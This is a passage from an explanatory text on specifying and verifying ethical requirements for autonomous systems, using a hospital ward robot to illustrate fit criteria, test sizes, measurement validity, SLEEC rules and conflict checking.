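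Letier and van Lamsweerde find the variables by looking at each condition that a goal imposes. In a mine, the water alarm should sound if, and only if, the water is too high. That gives two variables, missed alarms and false alarms. The targets are one missed alarm per 10,000 dangerous rises in water and one false alarm per 1,000 working shifts. The ward robot needs a similar pair. A robot that rolled away whenever a patient spoke would honour every refusal, but would also abandon a patient asking for water. The hospital should therefore also limit how often the robot leaves someone who has not refused.

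The method also links a broad target to the parts of a system. An ambulance's response time, for example, is the sum of the time it takes to mobilise, the expected travel time and any delay on the road. Suppose that, to leave, the robot has to pick up the patient's voice, recognise a refusal and find a clear path. If these steps fail independently, their probabilities of success multiply, so three steps that each succeed 99 per cent of the time give only 97 per cent overall. To reach 99 per cent overall, each step has to succeed about 99.7 per cent of the time, and the engineer can give that figure to the supplier of the speech software.

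Independence is a strong assumption, and checking it can reveal a shared point of failure. Letier and van Lamsweerde noticed in their mine example that the same water sensor started the pump and triggered the alarm for a failed pump, so a fault in the sensor could disable both. A robot that used one microphone to hear both refusals and the spoken emergency stop would have the same weakness.

They calculated that 84, 93 and 95 per cent of ambulances would arrive within 14 minutes under the three dispatching systems they compared. They described their inputs as plausible but fictitious. When they assumed more errors in the ambulance records and more failed mobilisations, the best system's figure fell to 90 per cent. They regard such figures as a guide to which design is better, not as forecasts. They had applied the method to two safety-critical systems but had not yet checked its predictions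 against operational data.

Even so, the percentages have an advantage over numerical weights in a goal model, because a hospital can check a claim about 99 per cent of refusals and find out if it is wrong. Letier and van Lamsweerde ask what it would mean to say that "fast intervention" is satisfied to degree 0.7, and how anyone could find out that the figure was wrong.

### How many trials are enough

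Suppose the manufacturer sets up a mock ward where volunteers tell the robot to go away. If the robot honoured exactly 99 per cent of refusals in the long run, the chance that it would honour n independent refusals in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5 per cent at n = 299:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

So 299 trials without a failure support the claim of "at least 99 per cent" at 95 per cent confidence. This confidence level means that a robot whose success rate is below 99 per cent would pass the test less than one time in 20.

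If the hospital wants to allow one failure, it has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 473, so allowing for one failure adds 174 trials. The hospital must also choose its plan before the test begins. If it runs 299 trials, sees one failure and then continues to 473, a robot just short of the target gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises to about 7.6 per cent.

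Even a robot that honours 99.5 per cent of refusals, which is above the target, would fail the 299-trial test more than three times in four. A manufacturer who is confident in the robot may therefore prefer a longer test that allows several failures.

This arithmetic is useful only if the trials are independent and resemble conditions on the ward. One volunteer who says "go away" 299 times has tested one voice and one phrase. A hundred healthy engineers speaking clearly would be better, but still a poor substitute for patients who have just woken up, some of whom are not wearing their dentures.

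### What an average hides

Now suppose the robot is at work and patients refuse it 1,000 times. It honours 99 per cent of the 900 requests from patients whose speech its software handles well, and 80 per cent of the 100 requests from patients with a strong accent. Overall,

(900 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.80) ÷ 1,000 = 97.1%

This result narrowly misses the target, but most of the failures involved patients with a strong accent. They made a tenth of the requests but accounted for 20 of the 29 ignored refusals, so the robot was 20 times as likely to ignore them as other patients. The average could still meet the target if fewer patients had a strong accent and the robot did slightly better with everyone else. For example, if patients with a strong accent made only 40 of the 1,000 requests and the robot honoured 32 of them (still 80 per cent), along with 959 of the other 960, the average would be 99.1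 per cent.

The obvious remedy is to apply the threshold to each group separately, as with the percentage of unintrusive bedside checks. This takes many more trials, because each group needs its own 299 without a failure. Without them, testing can easily miss failures that affect a small group. If only three of the original 299 trials had used a speaker with a strong accent, a robot that ignored a fifth of refusals from such speakers would have had about an even chance of passing all three.

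Somebody also has to decide which groups to test. On a hospital ward, these could include patients with different accents, patients who can only whisper after throat surgery, and patients with dementia, who may refuse by turning to the wall.

### Official guidance on evaluation

ISO/IEC TS 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024) accompanies the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059 and gives guidance on evaluating AI systems. It sets no exact measurements or thresholds, on the grounds that these depend on the system, so the hospital still has to choose its own figures, such as 5 seconds and 99 per cent. The guidance is more useful for finding what a fit criterion has left out.

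For user controllability, it suggests testing four aspects of a control function, and three of them expose gaps in the refusal criterion:

- Correctness: the system should carry out a correct instruction and stay as it is after an incorrect one. This covers the patient who did not refuse and whom the robot should not leave.
- Duration: the time the control takes, which the 5-second threshold already covers.
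- Reliability: the control should keep working when something goes wrong. Testers can introduce faults on purpose, for example by disconnecting one of the robot's microphones.
- Number of operations: how many things the user has to do. A robot that made the patient say its name, then "leave", then "yes, I am sure" could still move off within 5 seconds of the last word.

ISO/IEC also recommends test data that represent real operating conditions, tests on known groups to detect bias, and field trials when the test environment may differ from actual use. Developers should choose the final settings, such as the cut-off in a classifier, with the "business users". In the robot, the cut-off is the level of confidence that a patient has refused at which the robot leaves. A lower cut-off makes the robot respect more refusals but also leave more people who wanted help. If the business users are the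 hospital's managers and nurses, patients should help choose the cut-off too, because both kinds of mistake affect them.

The guidance on transparency is much vaguer. Information should be open, comprehensive and understandable to stakeholders, but assessors have no test for whether it is.

### Levels, trees and percentages

Percentages work for refusals because refusals are separate, countable events. Transparency is harder to count, and the IEEE standard on it uses ordered levels instead. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of that standard, which IEEE published as IEEE 7001-2021. The standard defines a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the highest achievable level) for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

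The groups need different things. An accident investigator might need a recording of the robot's decisions, like an aircraft's black box. Members of the public should, first of all, be unlikely to mistake the system for anything but a machine. Winfield and colleagues suggest that a care robot give its user a simple answer to "why did you do that?" and, at a higher level, answer "what would you do if I fell down?" Level 1 was roughly what was expected of a well-designed system at the time, and some of the higher levels needed solutions that were still being researched. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the published levels run from minimally acceptable to stringent.

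Each level requires a particular property, and the assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has it. This turns a matter of degree into a series of yes-or-no questions, which two assessors are more likely to answer alike. The levels are ordered, but the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. A hospital can therefore reasonably demand "at least level 3 for users", but it should not average the levels for different groups, for example by rating a robot at level 4 for investigators and level 0 for patients as level 2 overall.

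An indicator tree breaks a value into smaller questions. The best-known example here is the VCIO model, named after values, criteria, indicators and observables, which the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) applied to transparency, justice and accountability. One branch for the ward robot might look like this:

- Value: privacy.
- Criterion: the patient controls when the robot observes her.
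- Indicator: how can she switch the camera off?
- Observables, from best to worst: with a word or a button at the bed; by asking a nurse; not at all.

An assessor can check the observables at the bedside. The group behind the model wanted to use it for a label. Bertelsmann Stiftung, the German foundation that published the proposal, describes graded ratings instead of a single seal of approval. The ratings cover transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. A later specification, VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, has five values, with fairness in place of justice and no sustainability. It also adds a procedure for combining the indicators into trust classes.

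Combining the separate grades into a total is the risky step. If a hospital averaged them, excellent record-keeping could make up for a camera that the patient cannot switch off. If it used the lowest grade, it could reject a good robot over a trivial defect. A buyer can learn more from the separate grades than from the total.

| Scale | What the assessor records | What the result supports | Main weakness |
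|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered levels | Whether the system has the property that a level demands | A minimum level for each group of people | The steps may differ in size, so averages mean little |
| Indicator tree | A graded answer for each indicator | A profile of strengths and weaknesses | The overall grade depends on the rule for combining answers |
| Statistical measure | How often something happened, and in how many cases | A threshold with a stated confidence, and the size of differences between designs | It misses whatever nobody counted |

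A hospital, for example, might combine all three by using a tree to decide what to look at, requiring a certain level of transparency for patients, and counting refusals.

### Explainability as a test case

Requirements engineers have studied explainability more than most other ethical qualities, so it gives some idea of how far measurement can get. They have not agreed on a definition. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), a study of how to tell when users need an explanation, describes explainability in general terms as the ability of software "to be explained to its stakeholders". The draft IEEE standard defined it as the extent to which a system's internal state and decisions are accessible to non-experts. A robot whose logs only an accident investigator can follow might be explainable under the first definition but not the second. In August 2026, *In Terms of Explainability* (2026)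 was still comparing existing definitions to derive unified ones, and it listed further requirements on which explainability depends.

Explanations can make software more transparent and easier to learn, but they can also harm its performance and security and raise its cost, according to a literature review summarised in *Identifying Explanation Needs*. Complicated explanations can also confuse the people they are meant to help. The number of explanations per night would therefore be a bad measure for the ward robot, especially since patients mostly want to sleep.

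One problem with asking users what they want is the "why-not mentality" that Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Quality Properties to Practice*. Users who are asked whether they would like an explanation tend to agree because the drawbacks do not occur to them. Earlier researchers tried to detect the need for an explanation from biometric signals instead, but the signals did not predict it reliably.

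Obaidi and colleagues developed a guideline to help engineers write better explainability requirements. They collected properties of a good requirement from the literature and three interviews, and 20 practitioners rated 21 of them. The resulting guideline has ten properties. One is verifiability, for which they recommend specifying measurable criteria such as "time, counts, percentages" and avoiding words like "user-friendly". They then built the guideline into a tool that uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to draft and check requirements.

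Six practitioners took an average of 1 minute 51 seconds to write requirements by hand and 1 minute 25 seconds with the tool. They always used the tool second, so practice may explain some of the time saved. Ratings from 18 developers showed no significant difference in quality. The model was small and old by 2026, so a current one might do better.

The requirement that developers found hardest to implement was for explanations that would make a mathematics app "easier to understand". It did not specify which parts of the app were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how anyone could check that they had worked. The tool produced this requirement even though its instructions included a rule that requirements be verifiable.

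The practitioners had also ranked correctness, meaning that a requirement matches what people actually need, among the most important properties. Obaidi and colleagues left it out of the guideline because nobody can judge it from the text alone. That is sensible for a writing tool, but a requirement can then follow the whole guideline and still be pointless. For example, "On 95 per cent of visits, the robot states its reason for coming within 10 seconds, in at most 15 words" is easy to verify but doesn't help a patient who wants to know whether the robot is filming her.

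### The stand-in and the value

The refusal criterion has the same weakness. A robot could leave within 4 seconds, wait in the corridor for a minute and come back, repeating this all night, and still meet the criterion every time. Any measure of an ethical quality will arguably have this problem, because the measure is never the value itself. Spiekermann and Winkler hold that human values are accessible more to "emotional intuition" than to objective measures. If so, a hospital that tries to measure respect will measure something else that can be counted.

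*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies long-established methods from social science to computer systems. A construct is something researchers can't observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, and must infer from what they can observe. They then ask whether the measurement is reliable, meaning it gives similar results in similar cases, and valid, meaning it captures the construct. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of effectiveness and 96 the following year. He had probably not changed that much, so the measure was unreliable.

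Validity is harder to establish. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, which the table applies to the robot's leaving time.

| Aspect | Question | Applied to the refusal measure |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A robot that nurses call pushy should not get the top score |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct? | Leaving time ignores a robot that keeps coming back |
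| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures? | High scores should go with patients' reports that the robot heeded them |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else? | If clear speakers get much better results, it partly measures diction |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that it leaves out? | Patients whose refusals fail should more often ask staff to remove the robot |
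| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded beliefs about the construct? | Patients who can send the robot away should feel more in control |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measure? | Designers may make refusing harder, so that fewer refusals can fail |

A plausible proxy measure can fail badly. Some American health systems use software to pick out patients who would benefit from extra care, and many of these programs use the cost of a patient's care to estimate need. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, but patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. Researchers who examined one such program found that only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy. Measuring costs more accurately would not have helped, because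 the mistake was treating cost as need.

A measure that worked well in a study may stop working once somebody's job depends on it, because people have a reason to game it. Jacobs and Wallach report that when school districts used test-based scores to decide on teachers' employment, schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test. Similarly, the ward robot's manufacturer could train it to ask "Shall I stay and keep you safe?" in a worried voice. Fewer patients would refuse, and the robot would pass even though it respected refusals no better than before.

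These are good reasons not to equate a high score with respect, but they count less against measuring at all, because a low score can still rule a robot out. A robot that ignores one refusal in five does not respect refusals on any reasonable account of respect. The hospital can reject it without a complete theory of respect, and can treat a robot that passes as having avoided a known failure. Jacobs and Wallach likewise regard validity as a matter of degree and hold that evidence and argument can increase it.

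One way to increase it is to use several measures. For refusals, the hospital could also record how often the robot returns within half an hour without a new reason, and compare how many patients refuse this robot and another one. A sudden drop in refusals would be a reason to listen to how the robot asks. The measures should have different weaknesses, however. Jacobs and Wallach warn that scores predicting whether a defendant will reoffend may agree only because they all count arrests as crimes. Two robot measures could likewise agree misleadingly because both depend on the same speech software.

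A developer might also have a language model grade the robot's explanations, since this is cheaper than asking patients. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models as judges, and separates random errors, which make a judge unreliable, from systematic ones, which make it invalid. A judge that always preferred longer explanations would be consistent, but its scores would be invalid for a patient who needs a short explanation at three in the morning.

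The people affected can provide a check that does not depend on the robot's software. A researcher could ask patients in the morning whether the robot did as they wished, then compare their answers with the recorded leaving times. If patients often felt ignored even when the records were perfect, the measure would need to change. But some patients are reluctant to criticise anything in a hospital that is caring for them, and others will not remember the night, so a nurse or relative may have to observe on their behalf.

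Field checks can reveal whether a system behaves differently in ordinary use than in a test. Volkswagen's engineers exploited this difference with cars that passed the official emissions test but polluted on the road. A hospital can send someone to watch the robot on nights the manufacturer did not choose, and keep monitoring it after deployment. All this takes time and money and seems to be uncommon. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation.

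### When people disagree about the value itself

People sometimes disagree about a measure because they mean different things by the same value, and better evidence cannot settle that kind of dispute. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because the same share of each group's high-risk defendants went on to reoffend. Several researchers then proved that a system of this kind cannot be fair in both senses if the groups reoffend at different rates.

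The ward robot's fall detector could cause a similar argument. Suppose it analyses 1,000 sudden movements by frail patients, 100 of which are falls, and 1,000 by sturdier patients, 20 of which are falls. In both groups it detects 90 per cent of the falls and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the harmless movements, so its error rates are equal. But 90 of the 135 alarms for frail patients are real (67 per cent), compared with 18 of the 67 for sturdier patients (27 per cent). Nurses may learn to respond more slowly to alarms for the sturdier patients, including the 18 for real falls.

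One could call this detector fair because its error rates are the same for everyone, or unfair because an alarm is less likely to be correct for one patient than for another. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such debates are about values, and that holding them in mathematical terms makes them less accessible to the people most affected. The hospital should therefore explain to patients and nurses what each measure counts before it writes either one into a fit criterion.

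## Turning an ethical quality into rules of behaviour

A hospital can learn from 299 trials how often the ward robot leaves when a patient sends it away, but only after the manufacturer has built the robot. Engineers would like to find mistakes earlier, by running a program that checks the robot's design against its requirements. The program can't check a requirement like "respect the patient's choices", so engineers have to restate it as specific behaviour, for example that the robot moves away within 5 seconds of a refusal.

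*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) sets out the views of an IEEE working group on verification, the process of determining whether a system meets its requirements. Engineers have traditionally treated legal and ethical demands as non-functional, handled them at design time and left them out of verification. But whether an autonomous system meets those demands depends on what it decides, so the group wants methods for translating non-functional requirements into functional ones.

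Engineers already do this for safety. A company that counted accidents to confirm that a car has fewer than one per million hours of motorway driving would have to run unverified cars for a very long time. Engineers instead set targets for the sensors, brakes and control software, and they can do the same for the steps in the ward robot's response to a refusal.

### From a principle to a rule

Ethical requirements can be written as SLEEC rules, which state how a system should respond to particular events in light of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes five stages for deriving these rules. Its example is a robot that helps a person dress at home and can recognise speech, open and close the curtains, and call a human support team.

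In the first stage, stakeholders list the relevant principles. Townsend and colleagues start from seven duties named by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice and not harming others, and add principles from law, AI guidelines and local culture. They do not rank the principles, because they think a principle's importance depends on the setting.

In the second stage, the stakeholders look for a proxy for each principle, something concrete that the robot can act on. Consent and following the user's instructions are both proxies for autonomy. The stakeholders then match each proxy to a capability, since a robot can follow spoken instructions only if it can recognise speech. This gives a preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

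In the remaining stages, the stakeholders look for problems with that rule. Obeying the user could expose her to the neighbours, since she may be undressed. The stakeholders decide that privacy matters more here and add an exception, known in the literature as a "defeater": if she is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why. They then assess the new rule's effect on each principle. It helps privacy and explainability but harms autonomy, and a user whose robot refuses her may become very upset. They therefore add a second exception, under which the robot opens the curtains anyway if she is highly distressed. The process stops when further refinement would clearly add nothing relevant.

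Under the second exception, a user who screams gets her curtains opened, but one who calmly explains that she doesn't mind being seen is still refused, even though a calm decision is usually better evidence of what somebody wants. The stakeholders could add a third exception for the calm user, but only if they anticipate her case.

Townsend and colleagues class SLEEC rules as non-functional requirements, alongside dependability and performance. However, the curtain rule is functional by the short test for sorting requirements, because it concerns one action that the robot either performs or doesn't. The stakeholders derived the rule from privacy and autonomy, which are qualities.

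### Which exception wins

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use a version of these rules that a computer can process. Its general form is:

when *event* and *condition* then *response* within *time*

unless *condition* then *response*

The event might be a request or a fall. The conditions depend on "measures", which are facts the robot can look up, such as whether the user is dressed. The first condition, the time limit and the exceptions are optional. If an exception applies but has no response of its own, the rule imposes no obligation.

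When a robot's rule contains "unless", it also needs a clause beginning with "then" or "in which case" to specify what the robot should do when the exception applies. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, follow the logician W. V. Quine in reading "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". On this reading, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" doesn't specify what she does in Rome, where she might join remotely. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) adds that Quine's reading makes "unless" equivalent to "or", which causes logical inconsistencies in rules with several exceptions.

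Researchers also differ on what a robot should do when a rule has two exceptions. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) uses a curtain rule in which the robot warns a distressed user before opening the curtains. Troquard and colleagues nest the exceptions, so the distress exception applies only if the undress exception also holds. Calinescu and colleagues use a reading in which the last exception that holds applies, regardless of the earlier ones.

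| State of the user who asks | Nested exceptions | Last exception wins |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed and calm | Open | Open |
| Undressed and calm | Refuse and explain | Refuse and explain |
| Undressed and distressed | Warn and open | Warn and open |
| Dressed and distressed | Open | Warn and open |

The two readings differ only in the last row. Casadei and colleagues describe the second reading in words, but their formula expresses the first.

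A needless warning does little harm here, but the same ambiguity could be dangerous on a ward. Suppose the robot calls the nurse after a fall, unless the patient objects, in which case it asks whether she is hurt, unless she has hit her head, in which case it calls both the nurse and a doctor. A patient has hit her head and does not object. If the last exception applies to every head injury, the robot calls both, but if it applies only when the patient objects, the robot calls only the nurse. The rule should include the words "whether or not she objects" so that its meaning does not depend on the order of the clauses.

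### How a program finds conflicts

Rules can also contradict one another, especially when lawyers, nurses and engineers each write some of them. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of conflict. A rule has a vacuous conflict if the system can never trigger it without breaking some rule. For example, one rule might require a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, while another forbids opening them for 40 minutes after a request. A situational conflict arises only in some circumstances, so people reading the rules can easily miss it.

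Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a home-care robot. If a person is on the floor, the robot must call emergency support within 4 minutes. If the person does not assent, the robot must instead wait at least 4 minutes before calling. If the smoke alarm sounds, it must call within 2 minutes. Suppose the person refuses help at minute 0 and the alarm sounds at minute 1. The robot has to call by minute 3 but may not call until minute 4. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the deadline is minute 5, so the robot can obey both rules. The rules therefore conflict only if the alarm sounds within about two minutes of the refusal.

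Feng and colleagues find such cases with a satisfiability checker, a program that searches for a way to make a set of statements true together. Their software translates the rules into logical statements about events and times. To test a rule for a vacuous conflict, it adds the statement that the rule's trigger occurs, and the checker searches for a sequence of events that satisfies all the statements. If none exists, the rule has a vacuous conflict, and the checker's proof identifies the clauses responsible.

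To find situational conflicts, the checker searches for a history in which the system has not yet broken a rule but can no longer avoid breaking one. In the smoke alarm example, the ban on calling covers the whole period in which the robot has to call. The search can miss conflicts that arise only through a chain of later events, so situational conflicts may remain even if it finds none.

The same technique can reveal three other problems: a rule may be redundant, or the rules together may be too restrictive for the system to do part of its job, or insufficient to prevent behaviour that the stakeholders don't want. Calinescu and colleagues show that the home-care rules are too restrictive, because an unconscious person cannot assent to the robot making a call on her behalf, so the robot may not make it. The rule used assent as a proxy for autonomy, which failed for someone who could not make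 a choice. The revised rule bans calling without assent only if she is responsive, so the robot also needs a way to check whether she is, such as asking if she is okay.

Their fix for the smoke alarm is more questionable. They shorten the ban on calling after a refusal from 4 minutes to 1, which always leaves time to call before the 2-minute deadline. But the rule now allows the robot to call only a minute after someone refuses help. They also plan to give the smoke alarm priority in the running robot, so the shorter ban mostly affects people who refuse help when there is no fire. The checker can confirm that the new rules are consistent, but not that waiting one minute adequately respects someone's choice.

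### From a goal model to rules

A list of rules does not show why anyone wanted them or which of the system's functions they affect, so Silva Junior and colleagues generate the rules from a goal model. Their example is a body-sensor network, in which sensors measure a patient's vital signs and send them to a central hub that looks for emergencies. The patient can consent to full or partial monitoring and change her mind later.

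The model has three types of goal. Functional goals describe what the system is for, which here is monitoring vital signs. Normative goals express values, such as obtaining the patient's consent. Adaptation goals describe how the system should change when circumstances change, for example by adjusting the monitoring when the patient withdraws part of her consent.

The engineer fills in a form for each normative goal. These are the main entries for the goal "Vital Signs Consent", slightly reworded:

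| Attribute | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Achieve (the alternative is "maintain") |
| Source | Healthcare and data-protection regulations; medical ethics |
| Class | Ethical, legal and social |
| Principle | Autonomy |
| Proxy | Assent or consent |
| Added value | Preserved autonomy and less intrusion on privacy |
| Context event | The system meets the user |
| Condition | She knows the purpose and protocol, and consents to full tracking |
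| Event | The system has obtained consent to full tracking |
| Definition | Monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised |

Software then turns the goals and tasks into rules by inserting the entries into templates:

- Achieve goal: when *context event* and *condition* then *event*.
- Maintain goal: exists *event* and *condition* while *context event*.
- Starting a task: when *triggering event* and *precondition* then start the task.
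- Pursuing a task: when the task has started then pursue it within *time limit*.
- Finishing a task: when the system is pursuing the task and *postcondition* holds then record success, unless it does not hold, then report failure.
- Obstacle to a task: when *obstacle event* then do not pursue the task.

Inserting the consent goal into the first template gives roughly this rule: when the system meets a user who knows the purpose and consents to full tracking, it records her consent. The rule omits the restriction to authorised vital signs, which therefore has to come from the rules for other goals and tasks. The form's formal definition does contain the restriction, but only for sensors that the patient has not authorised while her consent status is "full". Read literally, the definition does not protect a patient whose consent is partial.

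The template for maintain goals is also weaker than its name suggests. In Feng and colleagues' definition, a statement that begins with "exists" needs to hold at only one moment. The checker can therefore show that the rules allow the goal to be met, but not that the system will maintain it throughout.

The conflict in the body-sensor network involved a task called "Track Patient Outdoors". One generated rule required the system to be pursuing this task within 300 seconds of starting it. Another prohibited the system from pursuing the task once it had applied the protocol for partial consent. If a patient withdrew part of her consent during outdoor tracking, the system could not obey both rules. Silva Junior and colleagues found this situational conflict with LEGOS-SLEEC, which grew out of Feng and colleagues' work. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes the tool as an editor in which stakeholders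 write rules, choose which problems to check for and receive a diagnosis that highlights the cause.

### What happened to the patient's consent

Two experts in requirements engineering and the body-sensor system's engineer met to settle the conflict, using the goal model and the diagnosis. The engineer said that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main purpose and compromise its integrity. The participants therefore rejected both halting the monitoring and simply reporting a failure.

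They agreed that after a patient reduces her consent, the system would anonymise the data it collected and change how it transmitted them. They dropped the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after a change of consent, and the software generated a new set of rules. Silva Junior and colleagues conclude that their approach can identify conflicts and support negotiation over them.

Under the new policy, the sensors keep collecting data outdoors after the patient has withdrawn her consent to it. The policy arguably still honours her wishes in part, since anonymous data reveal less about her, and this may satisfy her if she withdrew consent because she feared exposure. How well the policy protects her depends largely on the change in transmission. Silva Junior and colleagues first describe this option as preventing data from reaching the hub, which would protect her well, but when they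 describe the final agreement they mention only adjusting how the system sends data.

On balance, the participants redefined consent so that it governs only what happens to the measurements, and no longer what the sensors measure. The form for the consent goal names autonomy as the principle, but anonymisation protects privacy. If a patient asks the system not to measure her heart rate outdoors and the system measures it anonymously anyway, she keeps some of her privacy but no longer decides whether her heart rate is measured.

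Anonymity also fits poorly with detecting emergencies, because the system can send help to the right person only if it can link the data to her. Collecting truly anonymous data would do her little good.

The participants treated the sensors' lack of an off switch as fixed, although it is specific to this design. The process that Calinescu and colleagues propose would let the team go back and change the system's capabilities, for example by adding a sensor that the patient can turn off. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancelling the project a valid outcome if no combination of capabilities and rules is acceptable. An easier remedy would be to tell patients before they first consent that the sensors keep running outdoors, so that patients can decline the whole system.

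No patient took part in the session, and neither did a lawyer, although the goal's listed sources include data-protection regulations. If the law forbids the continued collection, the participants had no authority to drop the requirement. Deleting one of two conflicting rules always removes the conflict between them, so a later check that finds no conflict would not show that the compromise was fair.

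### Results on other systems

Feng and colleagues applied their method to nine systems, including an assistive-care robot, a drone that detects tree diseases and a driverless car that gives way to emergency vehicles. Eight stakeholders, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and three engineers, wrote 233 rules. They reviewed the rules by hand, and the software then analysed each system's rules in less than a minute.

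| Problem | Number that stakeholders confirmed |
|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 |
| Redundant rule | 8 |
| Rules too restrictive | 2 |
| Rules insufficient | 38 |

These figures add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62. The manual review probably explains why no vacuous conflicts remained. Each situational conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on a few of the 20 to 33 measures describing the surroundings, so it would have been hard to find by reading. The stakeholders dismissed six further warnings about insufficient rules as spurious. They added a rule in 60 per cent of the repairs.

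More than half of the confirmed problems were therefore gaps, which the checker can find only after somebody has described the behaviour to prevent. The stakeholders sometimes had to debate whether a behaviour, such as letting patients disconnect their health sensors, was bad. A patient's advocate might consider this a right while a safety analyst considers it a hazard, and the software would check the rules against either view.

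The body-sensor network, one of the nine systems, had 29 rules with no conflicts among them. Silva Junior and colleagues later generated rules for it from a goal model that included adaptation, and found one conflict. The conflicts a checker finds depend heavily on what the engineers model.

Feng and colleagues wrote the case studies themselves, but they kept the people who built the method separate from those who wrote the rules. They did not compare the tool with a control group. The stakeholders found the diagnoses helpful but also wanted suggested repairs, and said they would rather have used the tool while writing the rules.

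*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro, Cavalcanti et al., 2025) demonstrates another method on a firefighting drone and an assistive-dressing robot. It translates the rules into tock-CSP, a mathematical language for describing processes in which each tick of a clock is an event. The method compares rules in pairs, whereas Feng and colleagues analyse the whole set, but it can also check a model of the robot against the rules. The two demonstrations show that the method can be applied in different domains, but they do not show how often real projects contain such problems.

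### What a rule gains and loses

Engineers can check a design against a rule before they build the machine. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the home-care robot finished fetching pasta ingredients before it responded to a fall. The checking tool found a sequence of events in which the robot took five minutes to call for help, one minute longer than the rule allowed. A vaguer requirement, such as "respond promptly to falls", would not have exposed the mistake so clearly. Engineers can also enforce rules while a robot is operating, which is the subject of *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026). If they generate the rules from a goal model, they can trace each one back to the value it serves.

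Translating an ethical quality into rules loses differences of degree. Somebody has to decide whether a patient in a thin nightgown counts as "undressed" and how upset she must be to count as "highly distressed", and the rule then treats all patients on the same side of each threshold alike. Two robots can both obey the curtain rule even if one explains its refusal kindly and the other shouts it across the ward. The hospital still needs the quality goal and its contribution links to choose between them.

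Rules also fail in cases that nobody foresaw. Townsend and colleagues accept this, quoting Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. The revised home-care rule does cover the patient on the floor who wants nobody fetched. She is responsive and does not assent, so the ward robot must not call anyone for a minute. If a sleeping pill has confused her, she still responds and refuses, so the same rule applies. The hospital could add an exception for confusion, but the robot would then need to recognise it.

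Finally, the rule does not include the reason for it. Townsend and colleagues mention a user who is undressed at night with the lights off, when nobody outside could see her. Anyone who understands that the rule protects her privacy would know that the robot may open the curtains, but a robot that has only the rule will refuse to open them.

Defenders of the goal-based method can reply that the goal model keeps the reason for a rule. The form for the consent goal records the principle and the legal source, which are missing from the generated rule. Engineers can consult the model when they write a new exception, but this does not help a robot that meets the exception first. The record also helps only if people read it. In the body-sensor network, the three participants dropped the restriction on outdoor tracking even though the consent goal listed autonomy as its principle. A patient or an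 auditor can still see from the model that they replaced a protection of autonomy with a protection of privacy.

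## Choosing when ethical qualities conflict

Classing privacy as a quality allows designers to trade some of it for something else. This requires a rule for deciding how much to trade, and different rules can lead to different designs being chosen from the same measurements. The ward robot's design B came out ahead on the labels in a goal model, but the labels did not measure by how much, so suppose the hospital now tests all three designs.

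Design A, the camera linked to a ward server, sends pictures whenever someone moves. Design B, the camera with on-board analysis, now also sends the nurse a picture when it can't determine whether a patient has fallen. Design C is the wristband. The scores are invented.

| Design | Share of falls detected | Share of night hours in which no identifiable image leaves the device |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.40 |
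| B | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Of any two designs, one does better on falls and the other on privacy. The hospital therefore can't rule out any design without deciding how to weigh falls against privacy.

### Adding up the scores

The most familiar rule is a weighted sum. The hospital multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights:

A: 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.69

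B: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.925

C: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.90

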